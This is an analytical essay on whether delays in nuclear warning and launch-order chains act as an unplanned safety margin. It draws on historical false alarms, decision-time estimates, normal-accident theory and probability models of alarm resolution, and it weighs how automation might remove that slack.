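# Friction and delay in nuclear command chains as an unplanned safety margin

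## How a warning travels up and a launch order travels down

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, procedures and equipment through which a country detects a nuclear attack, tells its leader and carries the leader's orders to the forces. The American network has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). A warning passes through several people before it reaches the president, and a launch order passes through several more before it reaches a weapon. Each step takes time. False warnings go back to at least 1960, and officers have sometimes found errors during these delays. The question is whether the delay has worked as a safety margin, and whether automation is now removing it without anyone having decided to do so.

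The relay chain is the people and equipment that pass a warning up to a leader or an order down to a weapon crew. Friction is everything that makes the chain slower than its equipment alone would be, including handling, checking, confusion and reluctance. A safety margin is time in which someone can still find an error and stop its consequences. The margin is unplanned if it is only a side effect that nobody specified or maintains as a safeguard.

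A lot of the delay in the chain is deliberate. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement for American NC3: the weapons must always fire when the president orders it, and never without that order or by accident. Many of the checks described below exist to prevent unauthorized or accidental launches. The time a confused duty officer loses is unplanned, but it may have the same effect.

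### From the sensor to the president

In the first, mechanical step, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after lift-off and send the data to ground stations. The information then goes at once to three command centers: NORAD in Colorado Springs, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025).

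It is harder to learn what happens inside those centers, and the most detailed open account is four decades old. Marsh's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), traced the process as it then stood. At the ground station, computers interpreted the signal and drafted a message, an operator looked at the result, and the command post then checked that the station had really sent it. At NORAD, people did most of the work. Some called the sensor sites to ask whether they had the same launch on their own displays. Others compared the object with a catalog of more than 4,000 already in space, or reported on solar activity and any intelligence that might explain the signal. NORAD's commander combined these reports and stated how much confidence the warning deserved.

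High confidence required confirmation by two kinds of sensor, a rule that the military calls dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat, while ground radars track solid objects. A reflection of sunlight that sets off an infrared sensor should leave no radar track, so a false warning would pass only if both kinds of sensor were wrong at once. The rule still holds, and *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required, lists it among the checks on a warning, along with the judgment of human analysts and the conference that follows. The rule adds minutes because a radar can detect a missile only once the missile is within range. Marsh allowed three to seven minutes between the satellite's evaluated report and the radar's. Knight-Boyle puts radar detection of a long-range missile at roughly ten minutes after launch.

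While the radars search, people confer. In Marsh's account the conferences formed a ladder with three rungs:

- The missile display conference brought together the duty officers of four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon center, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force whose nuclear role STRATCOM has since taken over. Any of the four could call it. If the sensor sites had nothing on their displays, NORAD's commander ended the conference and the staff looked for the fault.
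- The threat assessment conference followed if the sites confirmed the data. It added senior officers, among them the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who judged the nature and size of the threat. They could also order protective steps, such as preparing the bombers for take-off.
- The missile attack conference added the president and all the remaining senior personnel. Formally it required high confidence, but in Marsh's timeline NORAD's commander could also call it with low confidence if the radars were slow to confirm.

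At each level, people make the judgment but depend on machines for evidence. Few warnings reached the higher levels. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which Marsh reproduced, add up to 999 missile display conferences on possible threats, not counting several thousand routine ones a year in most of that period. There were six threat assessment conferences in the same seven years. When she wrote, nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

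Current practice still seems to move through successive levels, though officials describe it more loosely. Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then increasingly senior people join, with the president last. Chambers and colleagues add that a conference can lead to a higher one or end when participants trace the signal to a false warning. But these steps are not mandatory. Knight-Boyle reports that in a massive surprise attack, the head of STRATCOM or the officer in charge of the Pentagon center would probably bring in the president immediately. In the most alarming case, then, the fewest people would assess the warning before it reached the president.

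A president may hear of an attack before radar has confirmed it, and must then decide whether to wait for confirmation. Launch on warning here means launching before impact on evidence from one kind of sensor, while launch under attack means launching before impact once two independent kinds agree. Marsh made the same distinction and held that the United States had a policy of launch under attack but not of launch on warning.

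Official usage varies, and not everyone accepted her description. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, recalls hints in the early 1980s that launching on warning had become embedded in Pentagon policy. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Union of Concerned Scientists treats the two terms as names for one practice and calls the official one misleading, because nobody can be certain of a nuclear attack until warheads explode. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, thinks much of this quarrel is beside the point, arguing that both the United States and Russia keep the option of launching on warning and neither has committed itself to using it.

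### From the president to the launch crews

When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon center opens a formal nuclear decision conference. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing a book of prepared strike plans. Knight-Boyle says the briefcase also holds secure communications gear, but the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says it does not. The president may pick a plan, ask for a new one if time permits, or do nothing, and needs no one else's agreement.

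Next, the command center has to confirm that the caller is the president. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, called the "biscuit", and officers check it. The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. People carry out this step too, though a machine at the National Security Agency generates the code.

The center then turns the order into an emergency action message (EAM), the coded, preformatted message that carries a US nuclear order to the forces. Knight-Boyle puts its length at only about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan's number, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Preparing the message is partly human and partly mechanical work, and the center could send it within a minute of the president's order. Transmission is mechanical and takes seconds. If an attack has destroyed the fixed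 centers, aircraft can send the message instead, and one type, the E-6B, can launch land-based missiles itself.

The crew that receives a launch order decodes the message, opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message. This check that the order is genuine is called authentication. It shows that the message came from someone with the right codes, but not that the president had good reason to send it. The crew has no independent information about the warning that led to the order.

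Under the two-person rule, nobody can carry out a critical step alone. A missile launch crew has two officers, who enter the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the same time. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer together open the safe that holds the firing key, and four people reportedly have to take part in the launch.

The rule stops a lone officer from starting a war, but it gives a reluctant officer little power to prevent a launch from the land-based force. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, each crew's key turn counts as a vote, and two votes are enough to fire them. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. The designers wanted the order to get through even if some crews were dead or unwilling, and their system also removed most of the delay that one doubtful crew could cause.

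The last step, ignition and flight, is mechanical. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the order. Submarines need about 15 minutes, or 12 according to Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher. After launch, nobody can recall or redirect the missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that they carry no self-destruct mechanism. Only bombers can turn back after take-off, but the United States took them off alert in 1991. Chambers and colleagues confirm that bombers still need time to get ready, so a president could not use them in the first half hour.

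All of this assumes that a warning started the process. A president might also start it unprompted, with no missiles in the air. The steps would be the same, but there would be no deadline, so friction would do no harm. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officers would then ask why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all.

### The minute budget

Once incoming missiles are in the air, every step must fit within the same half hour. Decision time is the time between a usable warning and the last moment a leader can give an order that the forces can still carry out. The launch sequence, which includes every step from the leader's order to the launch of missiles, must fit into the time that remains.

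Marsh calculated how much time the president would have if a Soviet land-based missile were launched on a 30-minute flight. The satellite system takes two minutes to report a launch and another 30 seconds to evaluate it. Radars confirm it between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, and NORAD's commander takes about 30 seconds to state a level of confidence. If the launch sequence takes three minutes, the president has 17 to 21 minutes, depending on how quickly the radars confirm the attack. A missile from a submarine off the American coast arrives after about twelve minutes, so the same calculation leaves the president very little time.

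| Time left for the president (Marsh, 1985) | 3-minute launch sequence | 6-minute launch sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | 17 to 21 minutes | 14 to 18 minutes |
| Submarine missile, 12-minute flight | 0 to 3 minutes | none |

The two columns differ only in the amount of friction assumed. Three minutes covers encoding, decoding and checking the order and operating the missiles. Marsh thought six more realistic, because a crew that received a real order would also need time for "shock, confusion, dismay, denial, and undue pressure". She could not have measured those extra minutes, since crews had only ever rehearsed. In her calculation, impact comes at a fixed time, so a planner who expects crews to hesitate has to take the extra minutes out of the president's decision time.

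The conferences added a little more delay. Each lasted about a minute and partly overlapped with the radar search. Marsh calculated that in the land-based case, with a three-minute launch sequence, the president would have 20.5 minutes. If the radars were slow, the president could have the same 20.5 minutes with a low-confidence warning, or wait for confirmation and have 17.5. In the submarine case, the president would have at most 2.5 minutes. Marsh also thought slow conferences could help expose a false alarm. If the computers predicted impact in ten minutes and the officers were still arguing after 15, there was probably no attack.

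Newer estimates are lower than these historical figures. The Congressional Research Service, in a briefing on launch authority that covers bills introduced in 2025, cites analysts who give the president less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates at most 12 minutes, "and likely much less". In its timeline, detection takes up to three minutes, the warning crews have three or four to judge the signal, and the president's briefing lasts no more than one. If the president then takes all 12 minutes, about ten of the 30 remain for the senior officers' discussion and for sending and carrying out the order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates that the president has two or three minutes at best.

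A missile from Russia still takes about half an hour to arrive. Estimates of the president's decision time differ mainly because analysts subtract different things from that half hour. Marsh subtracted little, and her 17 to 21 minutes include most of the consultation. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues for taking land-based missiles off alert, and a short decision time strengthens its case. Nobody has timed the whole chain under a real attack, so a range of two to 21 minutes is probably a fair picture of what outsiders know.

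The friction in the president's part of the chain is just as hard to estimate. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people who would advise on a launch have had little exposure to the procedure, and that its language and rules may confuse officials who have not prepared for it. They also argue that the president and advisers would go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and that a launch is one of several possible results. This differs from the usual picture, in which a warning leads straight to a launch.

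The time pressure on a president comes from wanting to be able to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads reach their silos. Submarines on patrol would survive and could retaliate later, so their slower launch matters less.

### Russia

Russian leaders face the same half hour in an American attack, but the Soviet Union developed the ability to act within it later than the United States did. It did not routinely keep armed bombers on alert, and until the early 1970s it had no warning system that would allow it to keep missiles on alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ford dates the first Soviet demonstration of a missile launch on warning to 1982 and the full deployment of warning satellites to 1987. According to some late Cold War estimates, up to 80 percent of the Soviet land-based force could launch within about three minutes of a valid order, compared with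 about 90 percent of the American Minuteman missiles.

The Russian chain differs most clearly from the American one at the bottom. Russia has land-based missiles on mobile launchers as well as in silos, and in Soviet times the mobile units spent most of their days in garrison. Western analysts believed that on a warning these units would scatter to surveyed positions before preparing to fire. This made them slower than silo missiles but also harder to destroy, so a leader had less reason to hurry. However, most Russian warheads on high alert are thought to sit on missiles in silos, where the pressure to launch before impact is the same as in the United States. Much less is public about the officers who assess a Russian warning or relay and authenticate a Russian order, so outsiders cannot draw up a minute-by-minute time budget like Marsh's for that part of the chain.

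## The argument that delay protects, and its conditions

The claim that friction protects against a mistaken launch, and that automation is removing this protection, has six parts. Each could be false even if the others are true, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

- Relays take time. Timelines such as Marsh's bear on this, and so would timings from exercises.
- Evidence against a false warning arrives during that time. Only the histories of actual false alarms can show how often it does, and after how many minutes.
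- Somebody who receives the evidence can act on it. The relevant evidence is the rules on who may end a conference or hold back an order, and cases in which a person did so.
- Nobody planned the protection. Design requirements and the designers' own explanations bear on this.
- Automation shortens the time. Program documents describe which steps a new system will speed up, but only timings from before and after would show how many minutes went.
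- Nobody weighs the loss. This is a claim about an absence, so a single official review that counted the lost time as a cost would go a long way toward refuting it.

A delay protects if contrary evidence arrives during it and somebody acts on that evidence, whether or not anyone planned the delay. The complaint about automation also depends on the useful part of the delay being unplanned, because officials are less likely to remove a safeguard by accident if it is written into their procedures.

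Some evidence suggests that the designers wanted speed. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a persistent critic of launch on warning, traced the American launch protocol to the early 1960s and the introduction of ballistic missiles. The planners concluded that the country had to respond before those missiles destroyed its command system. Any delay that remained despite their efforts was probably unplanned. But the two-sensor rule and the comparison of codes also slow the chain, and those are deliberate, so whether a delay was planned depends on which delay is meant.

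### Three sources of delay

Transmission and handling time is the time people and machines take to encode, route, decode and read a message. Required verification is the time spent on mandatory checks, such as waiting for a second sensor. Human hesitation is any time a person adds beyond that out of doubt, fear or confusion.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A country's warning center waits for radar to confirm any satellite report. A clerk then needs four minutes to encode the confirmed report and send it to the president's staff. Over the years, the center receives three false warnings.

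In one case, a technician has left a training program running, and it feeds simulated satellite and radar data into the live displays. The simulated attack satisfies the radar rule. It also looks exactly as the officers expect an attack to, so none of them hesitates. Three minutes later, the technician notices the mistake and telephones while the report is still on the clerk's desk.

In another case, the satellite reports sunlight on high clouds as five launches. Relations with the neighboring country are bad, and the officers are ready to believe the report. Nobody at the ground station knows it is false, so nobody would call to correct it, however slowly the clerk worked. The radars detect nothing, and the warning goes no further.

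In the last case, the neighbor has launched a real rocket carrying a research payload and sent the advance notice to the wrong office. Satellite and radar both track the rocket correctly, and the clerk forwards the report in the usual four minutes. An officer on the president's staff can't believe that anyone would start a nuclear war with one missile, so the officer puts off waking the president until the rocket's course is clear, and the rocket falls into the sea.

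Real errors don't divide so neatly, and two kinds of delay may well catch the same one. If the country replaced its clerk with a data link, it would still catch the false alarms caused by sunlight and the research rocket, but the simulated attack would reach the president's staff before the technician rang. Software that combined the sensor data and recommended a response would threaten the officer's judgment instead. Even if the radar rule stayed in force, the officer who doubted the single rocket would have to overrule the software's recommendation.

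Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect automation to bring both benefits and risks. It could process information quickly and give leaders more time in a crisis if used well, but poor use could make a warning system harder to understand and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also note that rule-based systems, which militaries have used in nuclear operations for decades, perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. The misdirected notice about the research rocket was one such situation.

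### When a delay is a margin

A delay is a safety margin only if new information arrives during it, the information reaches someone with the authority to stop the process, and the order to stop takes effect while the launch can still be cancelled.

New information does not always help. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* describes the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. Reports came in of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. Because the reports came together, they seemed to confirm one another. In those conditions, waiting can make a false picture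 more convincing, at least until somebody checks one of the reports.

Verification rules have a similar weakness if they count the political situation as evidence. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. Marsh described a stricter rule that required two kinds of sensor. If Blair is right, one faulty sensor during a tense week could have been enough for high confidence.

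Whether the information reaches the right person depends on whether a warning is moving up the chain or an order is moving down it. People who receive a warning can often wait before passing it on. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) includes Robert Gates's account of the false alarm of November 1979, in which President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard of a Soviet attack and chose to wait for confirmation before calling the president. A minute before he meant to call, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had the contrary evidence and could act on it. A missile crew that receives a launch order has no such evidence, so its slowness can help only if someone else discovers the error and sends a cancellation.

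The point of no return depends on the weapon. The National Security Archive describes "Positive Control", a system President Eisenhower approved in 1958 that let leaders send bombers up on a warning and hold them in the air before committing them to an attack. This moved the irrevocable decision to hours after take-off. With missiles, all the useful delay has to come before ignition.

### Why a slow chain can force an earlier decision

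The strongest objection is that friction reduces the time a leader can wait before deciding. The leader must decide early enough for the launch sequence to finish while a launch would still be useful. Ford, drawing on Blair's figures, puts the impact of Russian warheads about 20 minutes after NORAD's threat briefing and allows five to ten minutes for sending the order and firing the missiles. That leaves perhaps ten minutes for the decision. Every extra minute in the launch sequence forces the leader to decide a minute earlier, without any information that would have arrived in that minute.

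Friction on the way up has the same effect. If a report needs W minutes to climb from a sensor to the leader, the last sensor reading that can influence the decision is one from this moment:

T − L − W

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 25 minutes after the enemy's launch, L is ten minutes and W is five. The last useful reading comes at minute ten, which is roughly when radar first detects a long-range missile. Now suppose planners expect confusion among the crews and allow 12 minutes for the launch sequence. Because of this allowance, the last useful reading comes at minute eight, and the leader has to decide on the satellite's evidence alone, without the radar check that would have exposed a false warning.

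On this reasoning, a faster chain is safer if the leader uses the minutes gained to wait. Chambers and colleagues make a similar assumption when they suggest that leaders could use time saved through better sensing to consult advisers and compare responses. But they also worry that waiting can be a mistake, because a president who has too little time to become confident in the assessment might hold back, and the adversary might strike again.

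Blair's work gives reasons to doubt that a president would wait. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces late in the Cold War, on a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) reproduces a passage in which Blair called much of the process "quasi-automatic" and compared it to going to war by checklist. If that is right, a president might give the order as soon as the briefing ended, whether the deadline was two minutes away or ten, in which case a faster chain would only launch the missiles sooner.

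A slower launch sequence is safer in that case, but only if a cancellation would get through in time. Suppose the president gives the order at minute 12 and learns of the error at minute 15. If the cancellation travels down the same chain at the same speed, it arrives three minutes after the order, whether the chain takes four minutes or forty. It can catch up only if it travels faster than the order did, or if part of the delay comes after the order has arrived, while the crew is opening the safe, comparing codes or waiting for a set launch time. Slow transmission of the order therefore protects very little, though delay in the launch capsule might protect more.

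The same arithmetic applies to a false warning and its retraction as they move up the chain of command. In the invented example, the clerk's four-minute delay helped because the technician sent the correction by telephone. If the correction had joined the queue on the clerk's desk, the president's staff would have received the warning first.

Friction is also probably most dangerous at intermediate levels, where a launch is still possible but only on almost no evidence. If the chain is quick, the leader has time to wait. If it is so slow that T − L − W falls to zero, the leader cannot launch before impact, so the pressure to decide within minutes disappears. Marsh's estimate of zero to three minutes for a submarine attack falls in the intermediate range. Advocates of deliberate delays want to slow the chain beyond that range, while their critics, as Ford reports, fear a race to restore readiness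 during a crisis.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how leaders would use their time, and the American record contains almost no evidence about how presidents would. According to Chambers and colleagues, officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brzezinski's behavior suggests that a senior official will use the available minutes to wait. But he was deciding whether to make a telephone call, and he was alone, with no conference of officers waiting for an answer.

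### Tight coupling and slack

Safety researchers had terms for this problem before anyone applied them to launch orders. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow summarizes the theory he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however hard their operators try, because of two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that small failures can combine in ways nobody anticipated. The other is tight coupling, which *When Accidents Are Normal* describes, quoting Perrow's book, as "no slack or buffer or give between two items".

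Perrow's distinction between tight and loose coupling is close to the one between planned and unplanned margins. In a loosely coupled system, operators can delay steps, reorder them or find another method, and buffers are "fortuitously available". In a tightly coupled system, processing can't wait, the sequence is fixed, and the only buffers are those that designers put in deliberately. An unplanned safety margin is a fortuitous buffer, the kind engineers remove when they tighten a system. The system then stays as safe as before only if they notice what they removed and replace it.

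Three Mile Island shows how slack can give people time to correct a mistake. Four failures had combined, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow credits a newcomer, who arrived about two hours into the accident, with the insight that kept the whole core from melting. Nobody had planned the visit as a safeguard. A nuclear warning does not allow a two-hour wait, so anyone with a fresh view would already have to be on the telephone.

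Perrow's chart of industries and organizations puts military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow by the US health research agency AHRQ, explains tight coupling as time-dependence, meaning that once a process starts, it must finish within a certain period. In early warning, most of the coupling comes from the deadline that incoming missiles impose.

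Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. Fast, fixed processes need central control because only the top of the organization sees the whole system, but strange combinations of small failures need control lower down, where the operators nearest the fault are the only ones who can make sense of them. In a warning chain, the technician at the sensor may know that a display is unreliable, while the president knows whether there is a crisis. Slack gives each of them time to learn what the other knows.

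Bracken applied the idea to nuclear forces. Loose coupling lets an ordinary army lose one part and save the rest. A single submarine might destroy most of a nuclear force's bombers, or its leaders, so the force tries to react to every small threat immediately, from the center and by prearranged steps. The shift from loose to tight coupling joined warning systems to the control of weapons, and Bracken considered it the greatest change in nuclear forces in 25 years. In 1980, the failure of a 46-cent computer chip led crews to ready about a hundred B-52 bombers and a command aircraft to take off from Hawaii.

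Commanders could reverse those steps, and did, but the other side may be watching. In 1978 two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft. The submarines soon moved back. Bracken feared that in a crisis each side would read the other's precautions as threats and answer with more of its own. Calling off an alert does not undo what the other country's officers have already seen, so a delay before the last irrevocable step may still come too late to prevent escalation.

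He did not think a single fault was likely to start a war. In peacetime, layers of checks dealt safely with about 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982, and he judged the danger from any one failure to be much lower than it had been 25 years earlier. He worried about several errors happening at once during a high alert, when commanders remove some of the checks to react faster. If he was right, the number of false alarms caught in quiet years is a poor guide to how much margin would remain in a crisis.

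A command system can gain warning time and still lose slack. Ford reports Blair's finding that satellites added about 15 minutes of warning of a Soviet missile attack. Blair nevertheless thought the American system became more brittle, particularly after NORAD partly automated its work with computers around 1980. The president could have more time even as a fault in one computer could reach more of the force before anyone examined it. Borrowing from complexity theory, Ford suggests that a sound organization is loose enough to absorb a shock but tight enough to respond to it.

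### Sagan's dispute with high-reliability theory

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested these ideas against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory, whose proponents had studied dangerous operations with good safety records, such as aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices that these proponents credit for the good records: independent backup channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, constant training, and learning from near-misses.

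According to Perrow, Sagan tested both theories against the accidents and near-misses he found and judged high-reliability theory inadequate. Ford gives four reasons. Backups make a system more complicated and can hide errors or fail together. Local authority conflicts with the discipline that a tightly coupled organization needs. Training covers only the emergencies that somebody has imagined. Secrecy and the wish to avoid blame hinder learning. Perrow adds that Sagan improved normal accident theory by showing how rival groups inside the nuclear organizations pursued their own interests at the expense of safety.

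Sagan also argued that the system had tightened over time. In Ford's summary, it was not dangerously tight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but better sensors, computers and a force able to launch on warning later made it so. Before anyone was proposing modern AI for nuclear command, Sagan was already arguing that better equipment had used up a safety margin.

The official view at the time was closer to high-reliability theory. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might well cause another false alert, but that people would be reading the data and there would be "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan countered that the same alerts might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

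Both sides can cite the same incidents as evidence, a problem that Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls". Brown could say that the safeguards had worked every time. Sagan could answer that they had worked in favorable conditions, and that a record of near-misses is what one would expect before an accident. The absence of an accidental nuclear war is consistent with both a very safe system and a moderately dangerous one that has been lucky.

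The two theories lead to different expectations about friction. If Brown's human safeguards caught the false alarms, a careful organization could automate the relay of messages and keep its trained people in place. If catching them depended partly on delays that nobody had noticed, the organization would have trouble preserving those delays because it would not know which ones had mattered. Sagan's criticism of how officials explained the alarms makes this second possibility more plausible. Officials blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape, and investigators looking for a faulty part have little reason to record which delays gave people time to find it.

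## Probability models: what a minute is worth

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were not enough to establish whether the warning system was safe or people had just been lucky, so some researchers tried to calculate the risk. They compared how long officers take to recognize a false alarm with how long a leader can wait before deciding. An alarm becomes dangerous if it is still unexplained when the decision time runs out.

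### NORAD's conference counts

The models all draw on NORAD data from the same period. Marsh published the number of conferences for each year from 1977 to 1983.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
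| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold. NORAD had more sensitive sensors to test and calibrate, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for calling a conference. Marsh therefore did not think the rise meant the system was getting worse.

Researchers disagreed about which conferences to count as false alarms. In a 1984 paper, the mathematician Linn Sennott and the computer scientist Brian Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat. They also assumed that retaliation would be automatic if an alarm lasted past the deadline for launching. Marsh rejected both assumptions because officers settled nearly all of these conferences by ordinary checks, and people would still have to decide whether to launch. She counted only the threat assessment conferences, which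 reduced the number of false alarms from 999 to six.

Her description of those six is not quite right either. She wrote that the sensor site had nothing on its display for any of them. But Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski about a conference over real launches from the Kurile Islands, one of which had a possible track reaching Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes another, from October 1979, over a space object that a radar in Oregon registered as a submarine-launched missile. At least two of the six therefore began with a real object. This matters for any calculation that relies on a second sensor, because a real object can show up on both sensors.

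### One year or 19,500 years

Marsh estimated how long the country could expect to wait for an accidental war under each launch policy. She divided her six false alarms by six years, although the table covers seven, and got one a year. Under launch on warning, a single false alarm could start a war, so the expected wait was at least one year, or 14 months if the alarms are divided by seven years. The wait could be longer because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade a president to act on evidence from one kind of sensor.

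Under launch under attack, two false alarms on different kinds of sensors would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time she allowed for the launch sequence. She assumed that alarms arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. In a 30-minute attack, the second alarm must start within 27 minutes of the first to leave a three-minute overlap. At one alarm a year, the chance of this is about 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year:

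27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.000051

The expected wait is the inverse, 19,467 years. Marsh considered this a lower bound too, because her single rate of one a year included pairs of alarms from the same kind of sensor, which would not confirm each other.

The same calculation for a 12-minute submarine attack gives 58,400 years. The attack that leaves a president almost no time therefore appears three times safer than the one that leaves 17 minutes or more, because two unrelated faults are less likely to coincide in a shorter period. The calculation measures only how often the faults would coincide and doesn't account for how hard it would be for officers to recognize them in time.

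### When one cause sets off both sensors

The figure of 19,467 years holds only if the two alarms are independent. If one false alarm occurs each year and one in a hundred has a cause that triggers both satellite and radar warnings, the expected wait for a confirmed false alarm is 100 years. If the share is one in a thousand, the wait is 1,000 years. Chance coincidences would be the main danger only if fewer than about one alarm in 19,000 had a common cause, and six cases are too few to establish such a low share. Even if none of the six had a common cause, a standard statistical test could not rule out a share as high as 39 percent.

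A common cause can arise, for example, when training data or a faulty computer component introduces an error after the sensors have collected their data, and that error can then appear on displays at several command posts at once. A telephone call to the sensor sites can expose such an error, but if the sensors had detected a real rocket, the call would only confirm the detection.

Shared equipment also makes confirmation less independent than it looks. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly declassified STRATCOM instruction from 2011. The system that warns regional commanders of shorter-range missiles used some of the same satellites and ground stations as the system that warns the president, so a single faulty source might produce reports from both.

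*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Blair's finding that NORAD worried about sabotage and, during a nuclear crisis, was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. International tension would then affect how officers read every alarm, so the alarms could not usefully be treated as independent.

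Marsh partly recognized this problem, writing that the system's complexity protected only against isolated failures and might amplify mistakes when forces were on alert. On the other hand, she wrote, officers who had just dismissed one false alarm might take a second as further evidence of a broken system. Her figure is a fair estimate for unrelated faults in peacetime, but it greatly understates the whole risk.

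### A severe false alarm in half of long crises

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) built a mathematical model of the steps from a warning to a launch in a crisis. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and cited evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them into that policy. Using NORAD's data, they concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack.

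This is the probability of an alarm, and a leader might still refuse to launch. It is also a probability per crisis, so it cannot be compared directly with an annual figure. Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a probability of nuclear war has no meaning without a stated period. Hellman's best estimate is one crisis every 50 years, which Barrett and colleagues adopted as their most likely value. If half of those crises produced a severe false alarm, the chance of such an alarm would be about 1 percent a year.

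NORAD held an average of 143 conferences a year on possible threats. At that rate, there would be about 12 in a 30-day crisis, and roughly one in 17 conferences would have to last longer than the decision time to create a 50 percent chance of at least one doing so during the crisis. Whether that is likely depends on how quickly officers resolve alarms.

### How many alarms outlast the decision time

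Barrett and colleagues took over from Wallace and colleagues the assumption that resolution times follow an exponential distribution. In other words, an unresolved alarm has the same chance of being explained in the next minute however long it has already lasted. If the average alarm takes y minutes to resolve and the leader has w minutes to decide, the probability that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is

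exp(−w/y)

Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. For an apparent attack by land-based missiles on the United States, their central estimate of w is 15.25 minutes under launch under attack. For an apparent submarine attack it is 3.25 minutes, and only under launch on warning, because waiting for a second kind of sensor would leave practically no time at all. These values give

exp(−15.25/3.5) ≈ 0.013

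exp(−3.25/3.5) ≈ 0.40

About 1.3 percent of alarms would outlast the longer decision time, and about 40 percent would outlast the shorter one.

If the leader loses three minutes, the probability that an alarm remains unresolved rises by a factor of exp(3/3.5), or about 2.4, in both cases. Losing a single minute raises it by about a third. After the three-minute loss, the submarine case has 15 seconds left, and 93 percent of alarms would still be unresolved. The other case has 12.25 minutes left, and 3 percent would be. The loss adds more than 50 unresolved alarms per hundred in the submarine case and fewer than two in the other.

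This also helps to explain the finding of Wallace and colleagues. If all 12 alarms in a month-long crisis looked like land-based attacks, with 15.25 minutes to decide, the chance that at least one would last past the deadline would be about 14 percent. If all of them looked like submarine attacks, it would be 99 percent. An estimate of one half lies between these, and it could be much higher or lower depending on the mix of alarms.

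The value of a minute depends heavily on y, for which Barrett and colleagues allowed anything from one minute to six.

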